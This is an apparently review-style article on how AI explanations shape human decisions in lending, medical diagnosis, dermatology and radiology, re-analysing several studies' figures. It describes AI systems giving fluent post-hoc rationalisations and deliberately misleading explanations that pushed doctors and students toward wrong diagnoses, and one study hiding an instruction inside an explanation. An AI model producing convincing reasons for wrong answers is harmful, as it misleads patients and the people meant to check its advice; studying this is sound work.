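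This behavior differs from the overreliance measured in the maze experiments, because the AI's recommendation was the profitable one and the objection was that it was unfair. An officer who skips the explanation can still approve both loans, but has less information for judging whether the score is fair. An officer who reads the explanation and takes the bonus anyway can judge the decision but will not change it. Both lack decision control, and a better explanation would not help either of them.

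### How much of the ignorance is wilful

Chan's experiment builds on a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007. In a common version, one player chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. One option also pays a stranger $5 and the other pays the stranger $1, but the player does not know which is which. They can find out for free before choosing. The player has to give up a dollar to be generous only if A is the worse option for the stranger. Many players choose A without finding out.

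Declining information is common across experiments. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions from studies of wilful ignorance. Given the option, 40% of people chose not to learn the consequences of their actions, according to Neuroscience News. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when researchers told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

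But people can also choose A without looking because they are lazy, confused or not paying attention. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) separated these reasons from the wish to avoid seeming selfish. In their control condition, the payment that would have gone to the player went to a second stranger. The player had nothing to gain from either option, so failing to look could not be a way to avoid facing a selfish choice. Many people still did not look. In an earlier version of the paper, Exley and Kessler (2021) estimated that at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance came from a wish to seem less selfish, to oneself or to others.

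In Chan's experiment, the people on fixed pay serve as a comparison group. The published figures imply that 54% to 64% of those paid for repayment skipped the explanation. The bonus added 8.8 points, only about a seventh or a sixth of that total. This is a rough estimate of the share who skipped the explanation to avoid discovering a conflict between the lender's interests and a borrower's. It may be too low, because some people on fixed pay might have had the same motive. Still, most of the people who declined the explanation probably had more ordinary reasons.

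*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) offers a way to sort those reasons. It applies Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people seek information if they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. People can misjudge all three. For example, someone who trusts an AI may expect its explanation to make no difference to what they do, and someone who has used it for weeks may think they already know how it works. The paper has no new data, but its scheme is useful because it separates not wanting to know from not expecting the explanation to help, which need different remedies.

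Chan's second experiment, which involved no fairness dilemma, found a clear case of people not seeing how an explanation would be useful. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan and said how much they would pay for an explanation of the AI's "high risk" label. The label might have been due to a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, which is a much better sign than having been fired.

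This should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the label is equally likely to be due to the gap or to heavy debts. If both are bad signs, and 80% of such borrowers default, a participant should predict default in either case. The explanation is then worthless because it cannot change the prediction. Now suppose the participant learns from the certificate that the gap is harmless. If the label was due to the gap, the borrower has, say, an 80% chance of repaying, but if it was due to debts, the chance is still 20%. The explanation now raises the participant's accuracy from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 80%.

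Yet the amount people would pay fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate, perhaps because they felt they knew enough. When Chan walked people through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%. Undervaluing the explanation matters for human control because people are most useful as a check on an AI when they know something it does not. Our emergency doctor may know that a patient has always had a pale patch on that part of the lung from an old scar. That makes it more important to find out whether the software based its diagnosis on the patch, but the doctor may feel less need to ask.

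### Seconds spent on an explanation

Always showing people an explanation, instead of letting them decline it, does not mean they will read it, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* The analysis covered 283 people, who used data such as grades and tuition debts to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right 73% of the time. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw which facts had mattered most to the suggestion, as highlights in the data, a bar chart or a written text.

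The researchers had assumed that people would read the explanations. To screen out anyone who was not taking the task seriously, they hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in the text of one explanation. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

However, participants were not simply clicking through. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. Final choices made in under two seconds were right more often (75.1%) than those that took over 20 seconds (66.8%), perhaps because people were quick on the easy cases. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Even so, participants' final accuracy was no better than if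 they had copied the AI every time.

People took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people are less interested in how an AI reached an answer if they have no reason to question it. This saves time when the person and the AI are both right, but when they make the same mistake, the person is likely to skim the explanation that might have revealed it.

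When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. How often they switched depended heavily on the format of the explanation, even though all three formats contained the same information.

| Compared with no explanation | Time on final choice | Odds of switching (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights in the data | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
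| Written text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

The text and the bar chart seem to have been more persuasive than no explanation, although the intervals are very wide. They did little to help people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Among people with no prior experience of AI who saw the text, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. People with experience were better at telling the two apart, at 51.1% and 36.9%, but they also rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected them. The researchers did this analysis after seeing unexpected data, and the comparisons between groups are only descriptive, so other researchers would need to repeat them. Until then, they are a reason not to treat time spent on an explanation as a sign of careful checking, since a long text takes longer to read.

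### Explanations as an option

Many organisations could put explanations behind a button and count this as transparency. Chan's results suggest that the people with the most to gain from a biased score will be the least likely to press it. Employees may use the button less than Chan's participants used his explanations, because the participants had to decide whether to see one, while a busy employee can ignore a button without deciding anything. Exley and Kessler cite a 2014 experiment by Grossman in which far fewer people avoided information when they had to actively choose whether to see it.

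A lender could require officers to open the explanation before they approve a loan. This would remove the excuse of not knowing, but many officers would probably only glance at it for a few seconds. A more promising approach is to have someone whose pay does not depend on repayment check for discrimination. Altiorem mentions access for auditors as a possible policy. An auditor can also compare thousands of scores at once, while an officer who sees one explanation at a time may not notice a pattern. Officers would still need explanations to combine the AI's score with what they know about an applicant. Chan's second experiment suggests that a short lesson on when an explanation is useful could help them do this.

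It is hard to know how large these effects would be in a bank. Chan's participants were not professional loan officers, and at most $1 of their own money was at stake, although the consequences for the borrowers were real. A larger bonus might make people keener to avoid bad news. Exley and Kessler found much the same pattern when they raised the stakes tenfold, but only from 60 cents to $6. Real officers also have to worry about managers, records of their decisions and laws against discrimination, any of which could make them more willing to look at the explanation, or more anxious to have nothing on file.

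The AI in Chan's experiment also made unusually confident predictions. Many real applicants fall between 10% and 90% risk, and a loan officer who is unsure about one of them has a stronger financial reason to read the explanation. Chan's participants could stay ignorant by declining once, while a loan officer would have to keep declining for years. A single explanation that listed race as a factor would make every later score from the same system suspect.

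## Medical students prescribing with explained advice

People in the loan experiment could decline an explanation, but medical software may show its reasons whether or not anyone asks for them. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how such reasons affect decisions. They recruited 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 cases, choosing between five possible diagnoses in each, for a total of 3,855 decisions, though the paper often calls the students physicians and the cases prescription scenarios.

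The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. It was right on 73.4% of the 817 cases in the question bank, while the students got 61.7% of questions right in a test without help. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis and others saw probabilities, such as 70% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. Half of each group also saw a reason. An earlier draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives an example in which the AI bases its diagnosis on pain in the lower right abdomen, a raised white blood cell count and a standard sign of appendicitis.

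In each case, the students first divided 100% among the five diagnoses according to how likely they thought each one was. They then saw a score for how certain these estimates were and predicted how the AI's advice would change it. Finally, they read the advice and divided the 100% again. The certainty score is the sum of the squared probabilities, so it ranges from 0.2 when every diagnosis gets 20% to 1 when a single diagnosis gets 100%.

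The payments rewarded honest estimates. For example, a student who put 80% on one diagnosis and 20% on another earned 1.92 yuan if the 80% diagnosis was right, and 0.72 yuan if the 20% one was. Better final estimates also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

### Right advice, wrong advice

Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the final probability students gave to the right diagnosis. Reasons raised average accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right (from 87.4% to 93.7%) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong (from 14.3% to 9.4%). The AI was right often enough that reasons raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points. With the beer reviews, reasons also helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

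If the two effects stayed the same size, reasons would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. With this AI, the reasons did more harm than good only if a point lost to wrong advice matters at least 3.5 times as much as a point gained from right advice. Even with reasons, the students' overall accuracy was about 71%, below the 73% they would have scored by putting everything on the AI's answer every time.

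Wrong advice did most of its damage even without a stated reason. According to the draft by Khanna and colleagues, students who began with the right diagnosis put an average of 79.9% on it before seeing wrong advice. This fell to 35.7% among those who saw the advice alone and 21.3% among those who also saw a reason. The recommendation lowered the average by about 44 points and the reason by another 14. All the students had committed to an answer first, but this gave them little protection. The instructions said that students would learn the right diagnosis at the end of each case, so they probably saw the AI make about four mistakes during the session.

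Reasons also made students rely more on right advice. Students who began with a wrong diagnosis and got right advice ended up putting 74.6% on the right diagnosis when the advice came without a reason and 88.4% when it came with one. When the student and the AI were both right from the start, a reason added only 0.6 points.

Khanna and colleagues report that stating the advice as probabilities increased the harm from the AI's reasons, even though probabilities show students that the AI is unsure and might be expected to make them more cautious.

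| Probability put on the right diagnosis | Without reasons | With reasons | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, single answer | 89.0% | 95.6% | +6.6 (1.1) |
| AI right, probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | +6.0 (1.0) |
| AI wrong, single answer | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 (2.1) |
| AI wrong, probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 (2.4) |

The harm from reasons was about twice as large with probabilities as with a single answer, but the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The table also shows that probabilities helped when the AI was wrong. Reasons removed most of that benefit, but students who saw probabilities with reasons still put slightly more weight on the right diagnosis (11.6%) than students who saw a single answer without reasons (10.4%).

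Khanna and colleagues argue that the two formats contain the same information, because a student who knows how often the AI is right can work out the probabilities from a single answer. But according to the instructions, the advice contained one or two suggested options, depending on the group. The second option must sometimes have been right, which might be why probabilities helped.

Reasons also made students more certain, even when the advice was wrong. With wrong advice, the average certainty score was 0.840 without reasons and 0.886 with them. This is roughly like going from 92% to 94% confidence in one's favourite diagnosis, so students were already very sure without reasons. With right advice, the score rose from 0.890 to 0.922. Because the score rose more when the advice was wrong, certainty was a slightly worse guide to whether the advice was right when students saw reasons. This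 could matter if a doctor orders another test only when in doubt.

### Skilled students who were unsure

People who would have got a case right without an AI are best placed to catch its mistakes. Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median by how accurate their first estimates were and, separately, by how certain they were.

| Students | Effect of reasons when AI right | Effect of reasons when AI wrong |
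|---|---|---|
| More skilled, confident | +5.0 (1.1) | −5.9 (3.3) |
| More skilled, unsure | +3.6 (1.9) | −12.4 (4.9) |
| Less skilled, confident | +14.9 (2.7) | −3.7 (3.6) |
| Less skilled, unsure | +4.8 (1.3) | −3.0 (1.8) |

The figures are percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Less skilled but confident students gained the most, 9.9 points on average over right and wrong advice. Skilled but unsure students lost the most from reasons for wrong advice, and on the figures in the table they came out 0.7 points worse off overall. (Elsewhere the paper gives them a gain of 1.0.)

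This exploratory analysis offers only thin evidence that skilled people who doubt themselves are easy to talk out of a right answer, though the idea is plausible. Among unsure students, the skilled ones lost about 9 points more than the less skilled when the AI gave reasons for wrong advice, with a standard error of about 6. The less skilled students' scores also had less room to fall. When those who were confident got wrong advice without reasons, they put only 8.6% on the right diagnosis, so adding reasons could not have lowered that figure by 12 points.

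### How much a good reason counts as evidence

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the model, the AI writes its reason to fit its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. Reasons for wrong advice are therefore as good, on average, as reasons for right advice. Readers nevertheless take a good reason as a sign that the advice is right, and give it a weight of

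**ψ = exp(λq)**

where q is how good the reason seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily good reasons persuade the reader. If either is zero, ψ is 1 and the reason has no effect.

With many human advisers, it makes sense to treat a good reason as evidence that the advice is right. The draft by Khanna and colleagues cites a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which explanations helped accurate financial advice spread between people, mainly because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a colleague can give a convincing reason for 80% of their right diagnoses but only 40% of their wrong ones. A convincing reason then doubles the odds that the colleague is right. Treating reasons as evidence could fail with a language model. If the model gives a convincing reason for 95% of its diagnoses, whether right or wrong, the reason should not change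 the odds.

The model assumes that reasons favour the recommended diagnosis and does not derive this. ψ depends only on the reason and the reader, so if it multiplied all five diagnoses equally, it would cancel out and leave students' beliefs unchanged. In their formula for students' final beliefs, Khanna and colleagues apply ψ only to the recommended diagnosis, a restriction that is missing from its definition.

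With ψ applied in this way, the formula is easiest to read in odds:

**odds after advice = odds before advice × 10.8 × ψ**

The 10.8 comes from the AI's accuracy. If a patient has pneumonia, the AI recommends pneumonia 73% of the time. If the patient has one of the other four illnesses and the AI's errors are evenly spread, it recommends pneumonia 6.75% of the time, and 73 divided by 6.75 is 10.8. A student who thinks all five diagnoses are equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 4 on pneumonia. A pneumonia recommendation without a persuasive reason raises the odds to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

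Khanna and colleagues used the formula in reverse to find how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. When the AI was right and gave reasons, students on average behaved as if it were 88.2% accurate, or 7.5 to 1. When it was right but gave no reasons, they behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, or 5.2 to 1. The reasons therefore multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. Comparing 7.5 with 2.7 would give a ψ of about 2.8, but that would include the extra weight students gave to right advice even without reasons.

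| Implied accuracy of the AI | Without reasons | With reasons | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% (5.2 to 1) | 88.2% (7.5 to 1) | 1.4 |
| AI wrong | 75.8% (3.1 to 1) | 79.2% (3.8 to 1) | 1.2 |

These conversions are rough because an average of percentages does not convert exactly to average odds. A student who initially gives a diagnosis a 30% chance would raise it to about 82% after reading the advice accurately, or to about 87% with a ψ of 1.4.

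The paper's main claim, that people treat the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it is, relies on the 88.2%, which comes only from cases where the AI was right. Going above the AI's 73% accuracy in those cases is not necessarily a mistake, because a student might recheck the case and see that the diagnosis fits. Someone with perfect judgement would trust every correct recommendation completely. The instructions also gave the AI's accuracy only as above 70%. The 79.2% for wrong advice, which is about six points too high, is better evidence of overreliance.

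Khanna and colleagues also conclude that reasons made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their evidence is that students' beliefs moved further when the advice came with reasons, and that this increase was larger when the advice was wrong. Distance is a poor measure of this, because a student who starts with the right answer has much further to move when the AI contradicts it. Measured in odds, reasons seem to have been about as persuasive for wrong advice as for right advice, or slightly less so. That fits the idea that reasons mainly make people more likely to accept advice, with little effect on their ability to spot mistakes.

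It is still an assumption that the reasons were equally good. The main measures all come from students' beliefs, so they cannot separate how good a reason seemed from how easily it persuaded students. A reason might also have worked by pointing students to a symptom they had missed, which would help when the advice was right, even if the writing did not impress them.

### Showing reasons selectively

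If reasons help in some cases and do harm in others, one remedy is to show them only where they help. Khanna and colleagues recommend this to regulators, and contrast it with the European Union's AI Act, which they read as requiring explanations for everyone. They estimate that showing reasons only when the AI is confident, or only to less skilled people, would work better than showing them to everyone.

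The estimates leave out how often each policy would show a reason. The confidence policy would show one in 52% of cases, and the skill policy would show one to 50% of students. There would be no benefit from reasons in the remaining cases, so the gain has to be averaged over all cases.

| Who sees reasons | Gain where shown (points) | Share of cases | Gain over all cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
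| Everyone | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Only when the AI is confident | 4.4 | 52% | 2.3 |
| Only less skilled students | 4.7 | 50% | 2.4 |

On these figures, showing reasons to everyone gives the highest accuracy. Withholding reasons from some students or cases would help only if reasons lowered accuracy there, but the table implies that reasons raised it by about two points. The paper reports that the most skilled quarter of students lost 2.0 points, but its own formula gives a gain of 0.4 (73% of 4.2 minus 27% of 10.0).

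A better argument for withholding reasons from skilled people is that reasons make them somewhat worse at catching errors. In the most skilled quarter, the gain from reasons when the advice is right barely outweighs the loss when it is wrong. Reasons would do this group more harm than good if a point lost to wrong advice mattered at least about 1.15 times as much as a point gained from right advice, and our emergency doctor could reasonably think it matters more than that. A hospital would still have to measure each doctor's skill and keep the measurements up to date, and doctors might object to a system that hides reasons from them because they are good at their jobs.

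The confidence policy depends on the AI's confidence predicting its accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence hardly did: the model was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident enough to show reasons, compared with 73.4% overall, which implies about 72% in the rest. In the draft, Khanna and colleagues had assumed 91% accuracy above the threshold. If confidence predicted accuracy that well, the software could simply show it to the doctor, or withhold the recommendation when confidence was low. Withholding only the reasons would still leave the doctor with a doubtful recommendation, which caused most of the harm in the experiment.

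If software gave reasons only when it was confident, doctors would also notice when reasons were missing and take that as a warning. This might make them more careful with doubtful advice, but it might also make reasons more persuasive when they appeared. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger, because each student either always saw reasons or never did.

Khanna and colleagues also estimate that showing reasons to everyone would be worth $1.82 billion a year, and that showing them only to less skilled people would be worth $2.59 billion. They multiply the gain in accuracy by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per diagnostic error. But 3.3% of 500 million is 16.5 million, which at $11,000 each comes to $181.5 billion, a hundred times the published figure for showing reasons to everyone. The corrected estimate would still be unreliable, because it treats a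 few points of probability in a multiple-choice test as errors avoided in real patients and applies one average cost to diagnoses all over the world. The claimed 43% advantage of showing reasons selectively also disappears once the gain is averaged over everyone.

Their proposal that developers test explanations in randomised trials before relying on them holds up better, because it does not depend on these estimates. Newer models are also much more capable than GPT-4o. If an AI were right 95% of the time and its reasons had the same effects, they would raise average accuracy by 5.7 points instead of 3.3. Errors would be rarer, but people used to good advice might be less likely to look for them.

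### When every reason is misleading

A second experiment with medical students found much more harm and hardly any benefit. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided 111 students who had not yet started their main hospital training into three groups of 37. All answered 25 questions modeled on the American medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI explanations and one saw misleading explanations, which often used true premises to support a wrong conclusion.

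The students answered 21% of the questions correctly with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). The difference between 21% and 23% was not statistically significant. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the one the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. The promoted answer therefore made up about 64% of all answers in the misleading group and about 20% in the group without explanations. With the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted answer, compared with 42% for less persuasive ones.

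Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 on a three-point scale to 1.90 for correct explanations and 1.92 for misleading ones. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way.

Teng and colleagues conclude that, for these students and this task, the harm from misleading explanations is larger and more robust than the benefit from correct ones. The lack of benefit is puzzling because students chose the answer promoted by a misleading explanation 64% of the time. Correct explanations that pointed as clearly to the right answer should have raised their score by far more than two points, so perhaps the correct explanations were less direct. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age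 of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that learners gain only shallow knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. That could explain why students would forget an explanation later, but not why they would get the question wrong with a correct explanation in front of them.

The two experiments also measured different things. Teng and colleagues compared explained advice with no AI help, so their 12-point drop combines the effects of the wrong answer and the reasons given for it. Khanna and colleagues separated these by giving some students the recommendation alone, and found that the recommendation caused most of the harm. The wrong advice in their experiment consisted of GPT-4o's own mistakes, mixed in with a larger number of right answers. In Teng and colleagues' trial, students in the misleading group received only bad advice, written to deceive them, on questions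 that they mostly could not answer alone. Their trial is therefore a useful test of how far a plausible reason can mislead a beginner, but a poor basis for estimating how often this will happen.

Beginners are probably also easier to mislead than practising doctors, although the evidence on doctors is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady despite convincing reasons for bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which flawed ChatGPT suggestions lowered physicians' scores.

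## Skin photographs and radiology scans read with AI explanations

The physicians whose accuracy held steady took part in the second of two online experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the work in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical training judged whether each photograph of skin showed an ordinary mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the second, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, diagnosed a much wider range of skin diseases.

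Each participant judged 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark, with advice from an AI. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the areas that had contributed most to the diagnosis, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons.

The written reasons were post-hoc rationalisations by design. Xu and colleagues trained their own image-recognition models to make the diagnoses. They then sent each photograph and its diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and told it to explain the diagnosis in a few bullet points. They did not tell GPT-4V how the first model had reached the diagnosis, and their instructions did not offer the option of disagreeing, so it had to find something in the photograph to support even a wrong diagnosis.

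### Lay people judging moles

The AI was right about 10 of each lay person's 12 photographs. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI.

| Change in accuracy with AI (points) | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
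| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Written reasons helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they increased the gain from right advice by 4.8 points and the loss from wrong advice by 6.5 points. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but together they widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6).

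With an AI this accurate, the reasons did more harm than good only if a point lost to wrong advice matters at least 3.7 times as much as a point gained from right advice. That could easily be true of skin cancer, because the AI mainly saved people from false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points for ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points for melanomas, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Being wrongly reassured about a melanoma by a written reason is far worse than going to an unnecessary appointment.

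The reasons may have been persuasive partly because they matched what people had just learned. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues taught the lay participants a standard checklist of melanoma signs, such as asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours, and they prompted GPT-4V to use the same checklist. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the shape of one half did not match the other. Anyone can see this in the photograph, but many harmless moles are slightly lopsided, so it does not show whether the diagnosis is right. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to make out.

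Poor written explanations also put people off correct AI advice less than poor pictures did. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but agreed only moderately. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from written reasons than from poorly chosen photographs, and about 11 points more than from poor heat maps. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the published version, that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague explanation is harder to contradict because it fits more photographs.

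Newer models still make mistakes on this kind of task. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave photographs of 200 biopsied lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each picked the right diagnosis from six options only 42% of the time, and both classified a melanoma on a patient's ear as harmless. An image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had trained further on skin images, was right 62% of the time. These lesions were harder than most, since even the harmless ones had worried a clinician enough to order a biopsy. But the result gives developers a reason to have a specialised network make the diagnosis and a language model explain it, the arrangement that misled Xu and colleagues' lay participants.

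### Physicians who were rarely right alone

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered as many as three diagnoses for each photograph, aided by a list of 445 skin diseases. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and with its help the physicians' first choice was right about 33% of the time.

According to the abstract of the 2025 preprint, physicians were resilient when the AI was wrong, while Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the AI's prediction and no explanation. Both can be true, because the first is about wrong advice and the second is about average accuracy over all cases. In the preprint, as in Zewe's report, physicians did better without explanations, gaining 25.8 points from the diagnosis alone and 17.7 points when they also saw written reasons. However, the 95% interval for that 8.1-point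 difference runs from 20.7 points worse with reasons to 4.4 points better. The results therefore offer no sign that reasons made physicians more accurate, and only a weak hint that reasons made them less accurate.

The evidence for resilience is also weaker than it sounds. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the four forms of advice, but it had little room to fall. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, and probably less on the cases the AI got wrong. A physician who would have wrongly diagnosed psoriasis could also follow the AI's advice and wrongly diagnose Lyme disease instead, which would leave the score unchanged. This could not happen in the lay experiment, which had only two possible answers. A better measure of the physicians' overreliance would be how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

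The physicians also made little use of good advice, so their independence was not appropriate reliance. If they had always put the AI's diagnosis first, their first choice would have been right about 79% of the time instead of 33%. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis below their own.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with an interval from 0.4 to 13.0. In the Columbia DBMI article on the study, Xu suggests that experts can test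 an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

Deferential people were also less accurate without the AI. Among lay people, they were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but the way they measured deference partly guarantees the result. Each lay person saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong, so somebody who ignored the AI and guessed at random would get both wrong a quarter of the time and be counted as deferential.

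Written reasons did appear to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without the AI. This could be useful in a clinic, where a physician who is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

Other studies of doctors have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a trial in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased AI predictions.

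### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Written reasons looked much more useful in an experiment with specialists. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI, and the other three got advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4. The first of these three got a brief answer, the second a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, and the third a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each.

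One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye that had spread. The brief answer was metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma" (a melanoma at the back of the eye). The step-by-step version covered her symptoms, scans and history and ended with a diagnosis of metastatic melanoma of the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

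Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. The table also shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, depending on whether the AI's diagnosis and its reasons were correct.

| | Brief answer | Step by step | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
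| Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Right diagnosis followed, sound reasons | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right diagnosis followed, flawed reasons | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, sound reasons | 25.0% | no such cases | 63.3% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, flawed reasons | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Part of the 7.2-point advantage may reflect better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 otherwise. Since radiologists followed about nine in ten correct diagnoses, one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points. That would leave a difference of about 3 points, which is small given that the interval for the 7.2-point advantage runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

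Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasons from the quality of the advice in two ways. After they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and reasons were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the brief answer. But when they looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 96% with the list and 90% with the brief answer. The percentages imply that only 8 of the 20 cases were left. Because accuracy was so high, the AI was probably right in most of them, so this comparison is a weak test of how well people catch errors.

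Radiologists were no better at catching the AI's errors when it gave step-by-step reasons than when it gave a brief answer. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with the brief answer. This conflicts with Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct an AI's errors. Step-by-step reasons did make radiologists more likely to accept right diagnoses, especially when the reasons contained mistakes. They followed 94.0% of right diagnoses with flawed step-by-step reasons and 90.8% of those with sound ones. If they had been checking each step, the flawed reasons should have made them more hesitant.

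This is still a better result than the one from Wuhan, because accepting more right diagnoses without accepting more wrong ones is an improvement, if other researchers can repeat it. But each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and the AI's mistakes came from only four to seven cases per format, which were not all the same across formats. The brief answer averaged 63 words and often included a short reason, so the experiment mostly compared long explanations with short ones.

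The list of five diagnoses gave the worst results. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases. Doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness. They cite research on fault trees (branching diagrams of possible causes), in which people tended to overlook causes missing from the diagram. A radiologist who read the list for the woman with the blind eye could have chosen among the five diagnoses without ever thinking of melanoma.

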